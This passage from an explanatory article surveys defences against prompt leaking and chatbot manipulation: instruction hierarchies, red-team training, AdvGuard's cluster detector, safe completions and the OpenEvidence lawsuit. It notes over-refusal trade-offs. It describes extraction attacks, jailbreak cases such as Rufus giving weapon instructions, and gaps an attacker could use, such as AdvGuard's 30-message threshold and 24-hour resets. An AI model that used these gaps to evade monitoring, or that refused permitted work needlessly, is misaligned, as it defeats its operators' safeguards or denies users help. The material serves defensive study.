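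But OWASP doesn't ask developers to publish their prompts. A developer can move passwords and permissions out of the prompt and still use PromptKeeper or AdvGuard to make the wording harder to steal. If the $5,000 limit exists only in the prompt, though, the bank needs to move it to the payment server before it spends money on hiding the text.

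## The view that the model should rank instructions by their source

When ordinary code can't enforce a rule, such as an AI tutor's rule against doing a student's homework, the developer depends on the model to follow it even when a user argues. Some model providers therefore train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of instructions by authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

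### The order of authority

In its short form, OpenAI's hierarchy runs from system to developer to user to tool. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the full order, from highest to lowest:

- Root rules appear only in the Model Spec, and no message can override them.
- System instructions also come only from OpenAI, but they can vary with the product or the user's age.
- Developer instructions come next, followed by user instructions.
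- Guidelines are defaults on matters such as tone, and they give way to context. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the default against swearing no longer applies.
- Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it.

If two instructions have the same rank, the later one wins.

Most user requests don't conflict with a higher instruction. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that sells cars. It should comply if a customer asks it to speak Spanish, but not if the customer tells it to sell a car for a dollar, as the Watsonville chatbot agreed to do. The paper also counts requests unrelated to the assistant's job, such as a question about fluid mechanics, as conflicts, so its definition includes repurposing. Under the Model Spec, a request conflicts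 with a higher instruction if it goes against that instruction's wording or implied intent.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a procedure. B₀ is the set of all possible replies. C₁, C₂ and so on are the sets of replies that each source would accept, starting with the highest source. At each step,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

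The model starts with every possible reply and narrows the choice one source at a time. If an instruction would leave no acceptable reply, the model ignores it.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives a simple example of conflicting instructions. A developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor and help without giving away the answer. A user then asks it to solve x² + 2x + 1 = 0 and give only the answer. The incorrect reply is "x = -1". The correct reply factors the equation into (x + 1)(x + 1) = 0 and asks which value of x makes this zero. The model cannot follow both instructions, so it should follow the developer's, which ranks above the user's.

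Taken literally, the formula would have the model discard the user's whole message, including the request for help with this equation. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim more carefully, as rejecting only the conflicting parts of a message and helping with the rest.

### One explanation for three kinds of manipulation

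Wallace and colleagues compare a language model with an operating system, which lets its core do things that ordinary programs can't. A model that doesn't rank instructions treats them all as if they came from the core. They argue that this explains prompt leaking, direct injection and jailbreaks. In each case, the model follows the user's instruction over one that should outrank it, such as the developer's order to keep the prompt confidential or the provider's safety rules.

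If all three have the same cause, one kind of training could reduce them all. The explanation fits jailbreaks least well. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a jailbreak often doesn't contradict any earlier instruction, because the model's safety behaviour comes from training rather than from a message. The provider can create such a conflict by writing a safety policy into the system message, as Guo and colleagues did in their tests.

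### Early training methods

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published their proposal in April 2024. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits them with the first training-based solution. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of artificial conversation.

The first kind of training example contained no conflict. Each example split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels of priority. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second kind, a lower-level instruction conflicted with a higher-level one. The model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level instruction, or to refuse if that was impossible. It also learned to refuse requests to repeat the system prompt but to answer simple questions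 about it, such as whether the model could browse the web.

The trained model resisted attacks better in all the main tests, by up to 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. This is weaker evidence for a common cause than it seems, because ranking alone can't easily explain the improvement. According to the paper's appendix, the jailbreak text in these tests was in the system message, which has the highest rank.

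Wallace and colleagues also tried describing the hierarchy in the system prompt without any special training, which worked much less well. With newer models, the difference between prompting and training can be small. Zheng and colleagues trained models to reason about which instruction takes precedence before answering, using 7,192 examples, half of which contained conflicting instructions. On the conflict tests in a benchmark called IHEval, Qwen3-8B scored 35% with ordinary reasoning, 46% with a short written reminder of the ranking, and 63% after training. The larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from 71% to 91% with the reminder alone, and training added less than two points.

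### How IH-Challenge works

In March 2026 OpenAI released IH-Challenge, a set of tasks for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers like those rewarded in training. OpenAI names three difficulties with teaching the instruction hierarchy this way.

First, a model may break a rule because the task is too complicated, even if it ranks the instructions correctly. Guo and colleagues therefore kept the tasks easy. Typical rules are to include the word "kiwi" in every reply, to write only valid JSON (a data format) or never to reveal a certain PIN.

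Second, people can disagree about whether a reply follows a rule, and a language model used as a judge makes mistakes. In IH-Challenge, a short Python program checks each reply instead. This limits the tasks to rules that a program can check, so the set contains no jailbreaks.

The third difficulty is that models learn shortcuts. If every training task that mentions a password rewards secrecy, a model can score well by refusing to discuss passwords at all. Some tasks therefore contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as failure. In one, the system prompt contains a password and a note that it isn't confidential.

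Each task has a higher-ranking instruction, a checking program and a blank space for a lower-ranking message. During training, a second language model with no safety guardrails fills in the blank:

1. The attacking model writes a message meant to make the other model break the rule.
2. Software inserts the message, collects the reply and runs the checking program.
3. The attacking model sees the result and revises its message, within a fixed number of attempts.
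4. The final message goes into the task. The model in training answers it several times, the program scores the answers, and training favours the ones that kept the rule.

The attacking model never changes, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on an opponent that keeps improving.

Guo and colleagues applied this training to GPT-5-Mini to produce GPT-5-Mini-R. Average robustness, the share of cases in which the model followed the higher-priority instruction, rose from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 benchmarks. In conflicts between developer and user instructions, which matter most to someone building a product, it rose from 83% to 95%. Some of the benchmarks were unlike the training tasks, so the model had learned more than specific tasks such as protecting PINs.

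With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% on difficult conversations modelled on real ChatGPT use, and the model did not become less helpful. The improvement includes both refusals and safe completions, which help with the acceptable part of a request.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, offered bounties for success, and let them refine their messages as they went. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R. When a second copy of the trained model checked the replies, the figure fell to 7.1%. Despite this substantial improvement, a persistent user could still sometimes get through.

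### How models differ

IH-Challenge tested one provider's training on one model. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) compared 32 model configurations from several providers. All three work at HiddenLayer, which sells AI security. Of the benchmark's 2,688 scenarios, 2,323 contain a conflict. In some, the user's request goes against the system prompt, and in others, a tool returns text containing an instruction the user never gave.

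Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the higher-ranked instruction in 84.6% of the conflicts with users and 69.6% of the conflicts with tool outputs. Models that did well on one kind usually did well on the other (the correlation was 0.83), with exceptions such as Grok 4.20, which scored 92.7% against users and only 61.2% against tool outputs. A developer whose product reads documents or web pages therefore can't rely on a good score against users.

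Compliance also depended on the type of rule. When users' instructions conflicted with the rules, models followed rules about topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but rules about which tools they could call only 71.0% of the time. When the system prompt banned all tools, compliance fell to 53.2%. This supports OWASP's advice to enforce permissions in code.

Compliance also depended on how a rule was worded, averaging 78.3% when the system prompt stated the rule plainly and 93.2% when it also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. So a defensive instruction can help a model follow a rule, even though about half of the prompts that Yang and colleagues extracted contained one. But each scenario has only one user message, so none resembles the hour of haggling that the British shop's owner described.

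A high score doesn't prove that a model ranks instructions by source, since it might have followed the same instruction wherever it appeared. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, separated the two possibilities. They gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible but harmless instructions, such as to answer in JSON or in plain prose. First they put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and then they put both in the user's message. Their measure of the system prompt's authority is

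authority = (share of replies following the instruction in the system prompt) − (share following it when it comes first in the user's message)

The result was clearly positive for three models, with Gemma-4-31B highest at +0.45. Two models showed almost no effect. The other three were less likely to follow an instruction when it was moved into the system prompt. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest result, at −0.29, and followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts.

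The same group could predict with 97% accuracy, using Llama's internal state before it wrote anything, which instruction it would follow. Predictions based only on which instructions and styles of wording they had used were 80% accurate. By adjusting the internal state, they raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts. The model's internal state therefore contains information about the conflict even when it follows the user's instruction, but adjusting that state has so far changed the outcome in only one small model.

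*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models and found that the order of instructions could matter more than their official rank. When two instructions in the same message conflicted, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. When a developer's policy at the start of the conversation conflicted with a later instruction, every Qwen model followed the later instruction in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which learned the hierarchy in training, followed the policy in most cases where they acted on an instruction. At most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged.

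A developer who switches to a cheaper model could therefore weaken every rule in the system prompt, even if the prompt stays the same.

### Training on conflicts between goals

One reason for the remaining failures may be that training covers too few kinds of conflict. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026), Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues distinguish goals, such as summarising a paper, from constraints, such as using exactly three bullet points. They found that IH-Challenge and a similar training set from NVIDIA included conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

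They made 9,544 examples of the missing kind by pairing instructions that operate on each other. In one, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags (labels that mark the start and end of a text), while the user's message tells it to swap capital and small letters in the system message. The correct reply is the user's message inside tags, and the incorrect reply is the system message with its capital and small letters swapped. A Python program can produce both, so training doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

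Users are unlikely to type such a request into a shop's chat window, but the training improved results on realistic tasks. Chen and colleagues measured each model's performance when instructions conflicted as a percentage of its performance when they didn't. The average rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. Adding the new examples to part of NVIDIA's training set raised the averages by 18.0 and 10.5 points compared with using that part alone. The researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the trained models.

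These examples teach a model to treat the lower-priority message as material to work on, even if it looks like a command. This suits a translation tool, which should translate whatever the user enters, but a general assistant also has to follow its users' commands. Average performance on tasks without conflicting instructions changed by less than two points in either direction, which is reassuring.

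### When no higher instruction applies

Ranking instructions by source can settle a conflict only after the model has recognised one. Suppose the British shop's system prompt had said nothing about discounts. A customer who asked for 80% off wouldn't be contradicting any written rule, so the model would have to work out from the shop's purpose that the owner would object. The Model Spec requires models to respect a developer's implied intent, but inferring that intent takes judgement, and the ranking doesn't help with that.

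The same problem affects safety. Unsafe behaviour fell to 0.7% when the system prompt included a written policy. The policy outranks the user's instructions, but the model still has to decide whether it covers a particular request, such as the question about mixing cleaning products.

McCauley and colleagues found a small sign of this difficulty. Average compliance with the rule was 85.8% when users openly asked the model to break it, and 83.1% when they made an ordinary-looking request that would have the same result.

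### Refusing too much

The easiest way for a model to avoid following a bad instruction is to refuse more requests. The model that Wallace and colleagues trained became worse at answering innocent questions about its system prompt and at handling harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. They expected more training data to solve the problem.

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of the training data by leaving out the tasks that penalise needless refusals. A provider that looked only at robustness would have chosen the model trained without those tasks, because its robustness score was 95.7%, compared with 94.1% for the model trained with them. But leaving them out lowered the score for avoiding over-refusal from 95.0% to 83.1%, and the score for helpfulness on safety-related conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%.

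Even the full training set made the model worse on two measures. GPT-5-Mini-R's replies beat those of an older OpenAI model, o1, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71% before training, and its score for matching users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI's summary lists both figures under the heading "No capability regressions". Part of the reason for the declines may be that the checking programs test only whether a reply obeys the higher instruction, not whether it is useful to the user, although Guo and colleagues mixed in some ordinary tasks to preserve the model's other abilities.

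### When the developer's instruction works against the user

A hierarchy gives users less protection from the developer than it gives the developer from users. If a shop uses the system prompt to tell the assistant to steer customers towards its most profitable products, a model that ranks instructions reliably will do so even when a customer asks for the best value.

OpenAI accepts some of this risk. The Model Spec gives developers "broad latitude" and relies on competition to discourage them from restricting users too much. That argument is stronger for restrictions that users notice, such as refusing to discuss a topic, than for biased recommendations, which users may never discover.

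The root rules set some limits, but objectivity has weaker protection because the Model Spec makes it a default that users and developers can override with explicit instructions. OpenAI has promised never to deliberately compromise objectivity through system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other developers to follow the same principle but does not require them to.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi pointed out that under an earlier edition of the spec, whoever was at the top level could change the other rules. The October 2025 edition partly addresses this by setting root rules that no message can override, including OpenAI's own system messages, but OpenAI still writes the root rules.

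A model provider can use system messages to protect users from developers, but only if the model ranks the provider above the developer. When system and developer instructions conflicted, GPT-5-Mini followed the system instruction 86% of the time, and GPT-5-Mini-R, which was trained on IH-Challenge, did no better.

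## The view that the model should judge requests by their context

An instruction hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, but a user can manipulate a product without contradicting any instruction. A customer who asks which of a shop's rules have exceptions may want to return a tent, or may be looking for a rule to exploit. People who favour judging requests in context argue that one message seldom contains enough evidence to distinguish these motives, so the product should also use information about its purpose, the conversation and the user.

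In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example of how little one message can reveal about a user's purpose. They asked o3, an older OpenAI model, for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance in two different ways. o3 fully answered the question that read like an engineering exercise but refused the blunter one. Anyone with bad intentions could therefore have got the details by choosing the first wording. In a summary for general readers, also titled *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI points out that the person asking might be preparing a holiday display, doing a school project or building explosives.

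### Four kinds of context

A developer can describe a product's purpose in the system prompt. A question about picking locks suits a training tool for locksmiths better than a homework app for children. But the purpose is the same for every user, so it can't help the model tell an honest locksmith from a burglar.

The conversation so far can help the model judge a request. A question about how the shop approves refunds is ordinary after a complaint about a torn tent, but less so after ten attempts to make the assistant list its instructions. The shop's software already sends the earlier messages to the model with each new one, so the developer doesn't need to collect anything extra.

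Earlier conversations matter because a user can always start a new one. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A security team could have good reasons to ask either question, but together they might point to a planned attack. A product can connect them only if it keeps some record of the first conversation.

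A user's account provides information from outside the chat, such as the account's age, past orders and any earlier warnings. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that automated systems flag ChatGPT accounts or conversations, and trained staff then read the flagged messages alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. Staff can dismiss the alert, pass it on for closer review or ban the user, including from any other accounts. Users can appeal. A shop that lets people chat without logging in has much less information for judging their requests.

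### Rufus and the restaurant chatbots

Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, shows how badly a product can judge requests when it ignores context. In *Bad Rufus*, Dror and Lanyado (2024) of Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI products, describe conversations they had with it in July 2024. Rufus gave them instructions for a home-made incendiary weapon without any jailbreak, and suggested where to buy the materials. In another exchange, it refused to help them find a T-shirt but listed shops that sold a dangerous chemical. When they asked for equipment for a robbery, Rufus refused, but the product links below the refusal offered what they had asked for.

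Dror and Lanyado partly attribute this to how Amazon had combined its guardrails with the software that retrieves information, though they were testing from outside and couldn't confirm the cause. Still, any check that considered the shop's purpose and the whole request should have allowed the T-shirt and stopped the rest.

Fast Company places such failures between late 2025 and early 2026, but Dror and Lanyado had published the T-shirt example in July 2024. Amazon has changed Rufus since then. Futurism warned Amazon about one ordinary product and later found that Rufus had begun declining questions about it when they followed messages about suicide. Rufus didn't decline such questions about other possibly dangerous products, so Amazon seems to have dealt with the reported example rather than the general problem.

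The restaurant stories are weaker evidence. Fast Company reported that the viral posts about McDonald's and Chipotle chatbots writing computer code appeared to be fakes. Despite Chipotle's denial, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that the company's chatbot, Pepper, did write code, and that technologist Rob Dezendorf connected it to a coding tool so that programmers could use it from there. If Gizmodo is right, a model that considered what a restaurant chain needs could have declined the coding requests, but Chipotle ended the free use by changing ordinary software.

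### Safe completions

OpenAI trained o3 to comply or refuse based on the request. With GPT-5, in August 2025, it switched to safe completions, a method that puts less weight on the user's apparent intent and more on what the answer would enable. The model gives as much help as the safety policy allows, even when the user's intent is unclear.

Training has two stages. In the first, a model receives a request together with the safety policy for its category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model removes unsafe answers. The model in training then learns from the remaining examples without seeing the policy, so it must learn to apply the policy from memory. It learns to answer harmless requests in full, to give general guidance where the details would be dangerous, and to refuse with a short reason and some alternatives when even partial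 help would be unsafe.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. Each answer receives a score between 0 and 1 for helpfulness, h, and another for safety, s. The reward is

r = h × s

As an illustration, suppose full instructions for something dangerous score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while general advice that refers to the official safety standard might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model earns the highest reward by giving the most useful answer that is still safe.

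OpenAI also changed the policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old one, the model refused any request that looked too much like a request for instructions. The new test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to causing harm, so the model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. If a user states an intention to hurt someone, the model should still refuse to give even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

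Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The version trained on safe completions was safer on requests with an unclear purpose and about as safe on the others. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less serious. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy judged its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons, against 30% for the version trained to refuse.

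The method makes some answers less useful to honest users. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 withheld the technical figures and instead offered a checklist of questions for suppliers. That is a sensible answer to a stranger, but a licensed display company would get less than it needs. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* favours moving away from refusals, whereas *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes still refusing the same requests but making the refusals more constructive, with explanations and safer alternatives.

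### Safety summaries

An answer that is safe for most people can still be dangerous for a particular person. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes how the company, which faces lawsuits over harmful conversations, tried to account for this. It first trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up within one conversation. It then introduced safety summaries for signs spread over several conversations.

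A safety summary is a short, factual note about something in an earlier conversation that may matter for safety. A model trained for safety reasoning writes it. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, which the post doesn't specify, and ChatGPT uses it only when relevant to a serious safety concern. The notes are separate from the memory that personalises ChatGPT's answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create them, how much earlier context to include and how long that context should influence the model.

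OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. It reported these improvements:

| | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

These are internal tests on deliberately difficult cases, and the post gives no baselines, so a 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. In the first case, most responses would still be unsafe.

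In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat an innocent user with suspicion in a later conversation. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about the average user, but it wouldn't reveal a problem that affected only a few people.

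The work covers self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, but it doesn't mention prompt leaking. A shop can borrow the idea of keeping a brief note instead of a full transcript, but the work offers little evidence that this would stop someone who wants a discount or a copy of the system prompt.

### Extraction attempts spread over many messages

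AdvGuard, a filter that Nayan and colleagues place between the user and the model, uses conversational context to defend against prompt leaking. It blocks obvious extraction attempts and groups similar messages into clusters that may reveal less obvious attempts.

A first classifier gives each message a risk score between 0 and 1, and AdvGuard blocks messages that score above 0.8. Nayan and colleagues used 10,000 ordinary queries to set how similar two of the remaining messages must be to count as linked, so that unrelated ones would mostly stay unlinked. A cluster of linked messages, C, then gets the score

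s_C = Σ w, summed over every link in C

where w is the similarity between the two messages that a link joins. Someone who keeps rewording the same request builds a large cluster with a high score.

A writer who asks for twenty revisions of one paragraph also sends many similar messages. AdvGuard therefore uses a statistical test to find clusters with unusually high scores, and a second classifier examines how the links in those clusters are arranged. The total score doesn't show the arrangement, because four equally strong links give the same total whether each message resembles the previous one or they all resemble a single original. The classifier learned from labelled examples which arrangements tend to come from attacks. When it identifies one, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

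Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on streams containing one hostile message for every nine ordinary ones. AdvGuard detected 91.14% to 100% of the hostile messages, depending on the attack and the ordinary messages around it, and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. When the ordinary messages came from multi-turn conversations, it detected every hostile message and wrongly flagged 1.34% to 3.42% of the others.

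Removing the later stages showed how much the context contributed. In the conversation tests, the first classifier alone detected 69% of hostile messages, and adding the cluster scores raised this to 100%. On WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the cluster scores reduced false alarms from 18.3% to 6.7%, and the second classifier reduced them further to 3.18%.

AdvGuard also resisted two automated attacks that could adjust their messages in response to its refusals. The attacks recovered the exact prompt in at most 1% of cases with AdvGuard, compared with 73% to 95% without a defence, depending on the model. PromptKeeper did about as well in the same tests, but it needs the model's token probabilities.

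The cluster analysis begins only when a cluster contains 30 messages, so an attacker who can extract the prompt in fewer has to get past only the first classifier. That classifier detected 69% of the attacks in the tests with conversations and at least 95% in a separate set of tests. AdvGuard also clears its records at regular intervals, for example every 24 hours, so a patient attacker can spread the work over several days.

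### Rare attackers and false alarms

One message in ten was hostile in AdvGuard's main tests. Attackers are probably much rarer in an ordinary product, so an alarm there would be less likely to indicate a real attack.

Suppose a product handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are hostile. A detector catches 95% of hostile conversations and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. It therefore catches 95 hostile conversations but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

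In general, if p is the share of conversations that are hostile, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

The same detector looks very different as attackers become rarer:

| Hostile conversations per million | Attackers caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
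| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

For half the alarms to be correct with 100 attackers in a million, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary conversation in 10,500. Small tests can't establish a rate that low. AdvGuard produced no false alarms in one set of tests, but each test included only about 1,000 ordinary cases. That result is consistent with a true rate of 0.3%, which would produce about 3,000 false alarms in a million conversations. Large products have far more conversations than that. Amazon has reported that more than 250 million customers used Rufus in one year.

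A second check can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. A second detector with the same error rates but completely independent mistakes would cut the 9,999 false alarms to about 100 and still catch 90 attackers. Real checks tend to make mistakes on the same cases. On WildChat, AdvGuard's second classifier only halved the false alarms.

The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the product does next. If it ends the session, as AdvGuard does, 9,999 innocent customers lose their assistant so that the developer can stop 95 attackers. If staff spend five minutes reviewing each alarm, they need about 840 hours. The product could instead continue the conversation more cautiously, perhaps by withholding a risky detail or requiring a person to approve a refund, which an innocent customer might barely notice. Context is therefore more useful for adjusting an answer than for deciding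 whom to shut out, at least until detectors become much more accurate.

### When users lie about context

Users supply much of the context themselves. Anyone can claim to be a nurse, a teacher or a security tester, and most products cannot check. Yuan and colleagues note that some jailbreaks begin with a respectable reason, such as coursework or security research, and then move from general discussion to specific instructions. A model that accepts these reasons may be easier to manipulate than one that ignores them.

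A longer conversation also gives a manipulator more material to exploit. The British shop's chatbot had reportedly been talking to the customer for an hour, and the customer used its earlier concessions to get larger ones. Access to the earlier messages didn't protect the model, because it treated them as a basis for further negotiation and not as a warning.

Some context is harder to fake. A user can't change what the developer built the product to do, and a long history of real orders takes time and money to create. A clean record is weaker evidence, since anyone can open a new account. One reasonable policy is to let an unverified claim make the product more cautious but never less cautious. A user who mentions wanting to poison someone gets less help, while a user who claims to be a pharmacist gets the same help as everyone else until the developer verifies the claim. The drawback is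 that real pharmacists get no extra help from products that can't verify their jobs.

Safe completions make lying less useful, because the model withholds the most dangerous details whatever reason the user gives. They protect less well against someone who gathers harmless-looking pieces of information from separate conversations. To catch that person, a provider or developer has to compare the conversations, which requires storing them.

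### The privacy cost of remembering

Many businesses that handle medical, financial or other confidential information want their model provider to keep none of it, an arrangement known as zero data retention. In 2026 Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days if they used its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. Axios quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike the policy but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

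Anthropic acknowledges in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on these terms. Its response is a system that still monitors activity over time and across accounts but lets customers keep the stored data in cloud infrastructure they control. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026 and to offer some customers zero data retention in the meantime.

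OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar approach called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, but its staff can't read the conversation. The system is for eligible business customers and doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions.

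This protects confidential information but makes false alarms harder to resolve. OpenAI has staff read flagged ChatGPT conversations because automated systems can miss a user's intent. Under Private Safety Processing, the customer has to investigate the alert and decide whether to share the conversation with OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details of how it would handle false positives. A hospital that triggers an alert with legitimate research may have to choose between disclosing some of that research and leaving the suspicion unresolved.

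## The view that the law should deter users who manipulate a product

None of these defences stops everyone. Users lose almost nothing when an attempt fails, but a successful attack can do the developer considerable harm. People who favour legal action want to change this by making users liable for what they do.

They argue that manipulating a product to get something its developer tried to protect is wrong even if the protection was weak, just as a weak lock doesn't entitle a burglar to come in. This argument is stronger for language models because, if David C is right that developers may never be able to rule out manipulation, a law that protected only products nobody could manipulate would protect none of them.

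OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant that answers doctors' clinical questions, also argues from incentives in its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025). It says that companies will have less reason to spend years testing and refining a product if others can take the results by manipulating it. It accepts that rivals test each other's products, which it compares to buying a competitor's soda and tasting it, but says that extracting the system prompt is more like sneaking onto the competitor's premises to get the recipe.

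### A chat with a rival's assistant

OpenEvidence gives registered healthcare professionals free, unlimited use of its assistant. To register, they enter a National Provider Identifier, a number the US government assigns to healthcare providers. Everyone else gets two questions a week and a version trained on less data.

In February 2025 OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian company with a competing assistant, in federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway's chief medical officer had registered with the identifier of a real practitioner in Florida and later sent dozens of messages meant to extract the system prompt. Some looked like questions about medicines.

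Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) gives a different account. According to Pathway, the chat lasted 15 minutes. The chief medical officer, a doctor licensed in Canada, had no American identifier to enter but gave a real name and email address. The assistant kept replying that the questions were outside its scope, and Pathway obtained nothing. Pathway also said that an OpenEvidence engineer had posed as a doctor to use Pathway's product.

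OpenEvidence didn't identify any part of the prompt that Pathway had obtained. It alleged Pathway's success only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for what they suspect but can't yet show. If Pathway's account is right, OpenEvidence's technical defences worked and the lawsuit was about a failed attempt.

The complaint made claims over trade secrets, breach of contract, unauthorised computer access, circumvention of technical protection and unfair competition. A developer might bring the first four against any manipulative user.

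### When a prompt is a trade secret

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. To win a case, the owner must show that someone acquired, disclosed or used the secret through improper means. In Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), Jahner mentions injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, and sizeable damages as possible remedies.

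The measures need only be reasonable. OpenEvidence listed encryption, confidentiality agreements with staff, limiting access to the prompt to the few employees who work on it, training the model to resist extraction, and banning suspicious accounts. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bloomberg Law that a court will eventually decide that a company did enough, even though someone clever got round its defences. The law firm Steptoe advises developers to filter inputs and outputs, limit repeated queries and keep logs, partly because these controls could help show that the developer meant the information to stay secret.

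A ban in the terms of use is much weaker evidence. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that a company can't release a product to the public, add a line forbidding reverse engineering and expect trade secret protection for something people can still easily work out.

A company that follows OWASP's advice can still claim its system prompt as a trade secret, but a company that publishes its prompt can't, because the text is no longer secret. Pathway Medical also used Anthropic's published prompts against OpenEvidence. It argued that if some leading companies publish their system prompts, a system prompt isn't automatically a trade secret, and OpenEvidence had to explain what was special about its own. OpenEvidence had called its prompt a "blueprint", a "brain" and a "crown jewel" but hadn't shown it to the court, even under seal. Courts expect a plaintiff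 to describe a trade secret clearly enough to distinguish it from common knowledge.

Lawyers and academics also disagree about how much a prompt is worth. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, described system prompts to Bloomberg Law as "a really thin layer of instructions" on top of an existing model and thought that OpenEvidence had exaggerated the damage. His description is fair for a short prompt but less so for one that a company has spent months testing, and a court would need to see the prompt to know which kind it was.

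### Deception or reverse engineering

The hardest question is whether prompt leaking, or talking a model into revealing its prompt, counts as improper means. The statute's examples of improper means include theft, misrepresentation and electronic espionage. It expressly excludes reverse engineering, which is studying a product to work out how it was made. According to Bush and Gray's *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a guide for companies and their lawyers, no court has decided which of these descriptions fits prompt leaking.

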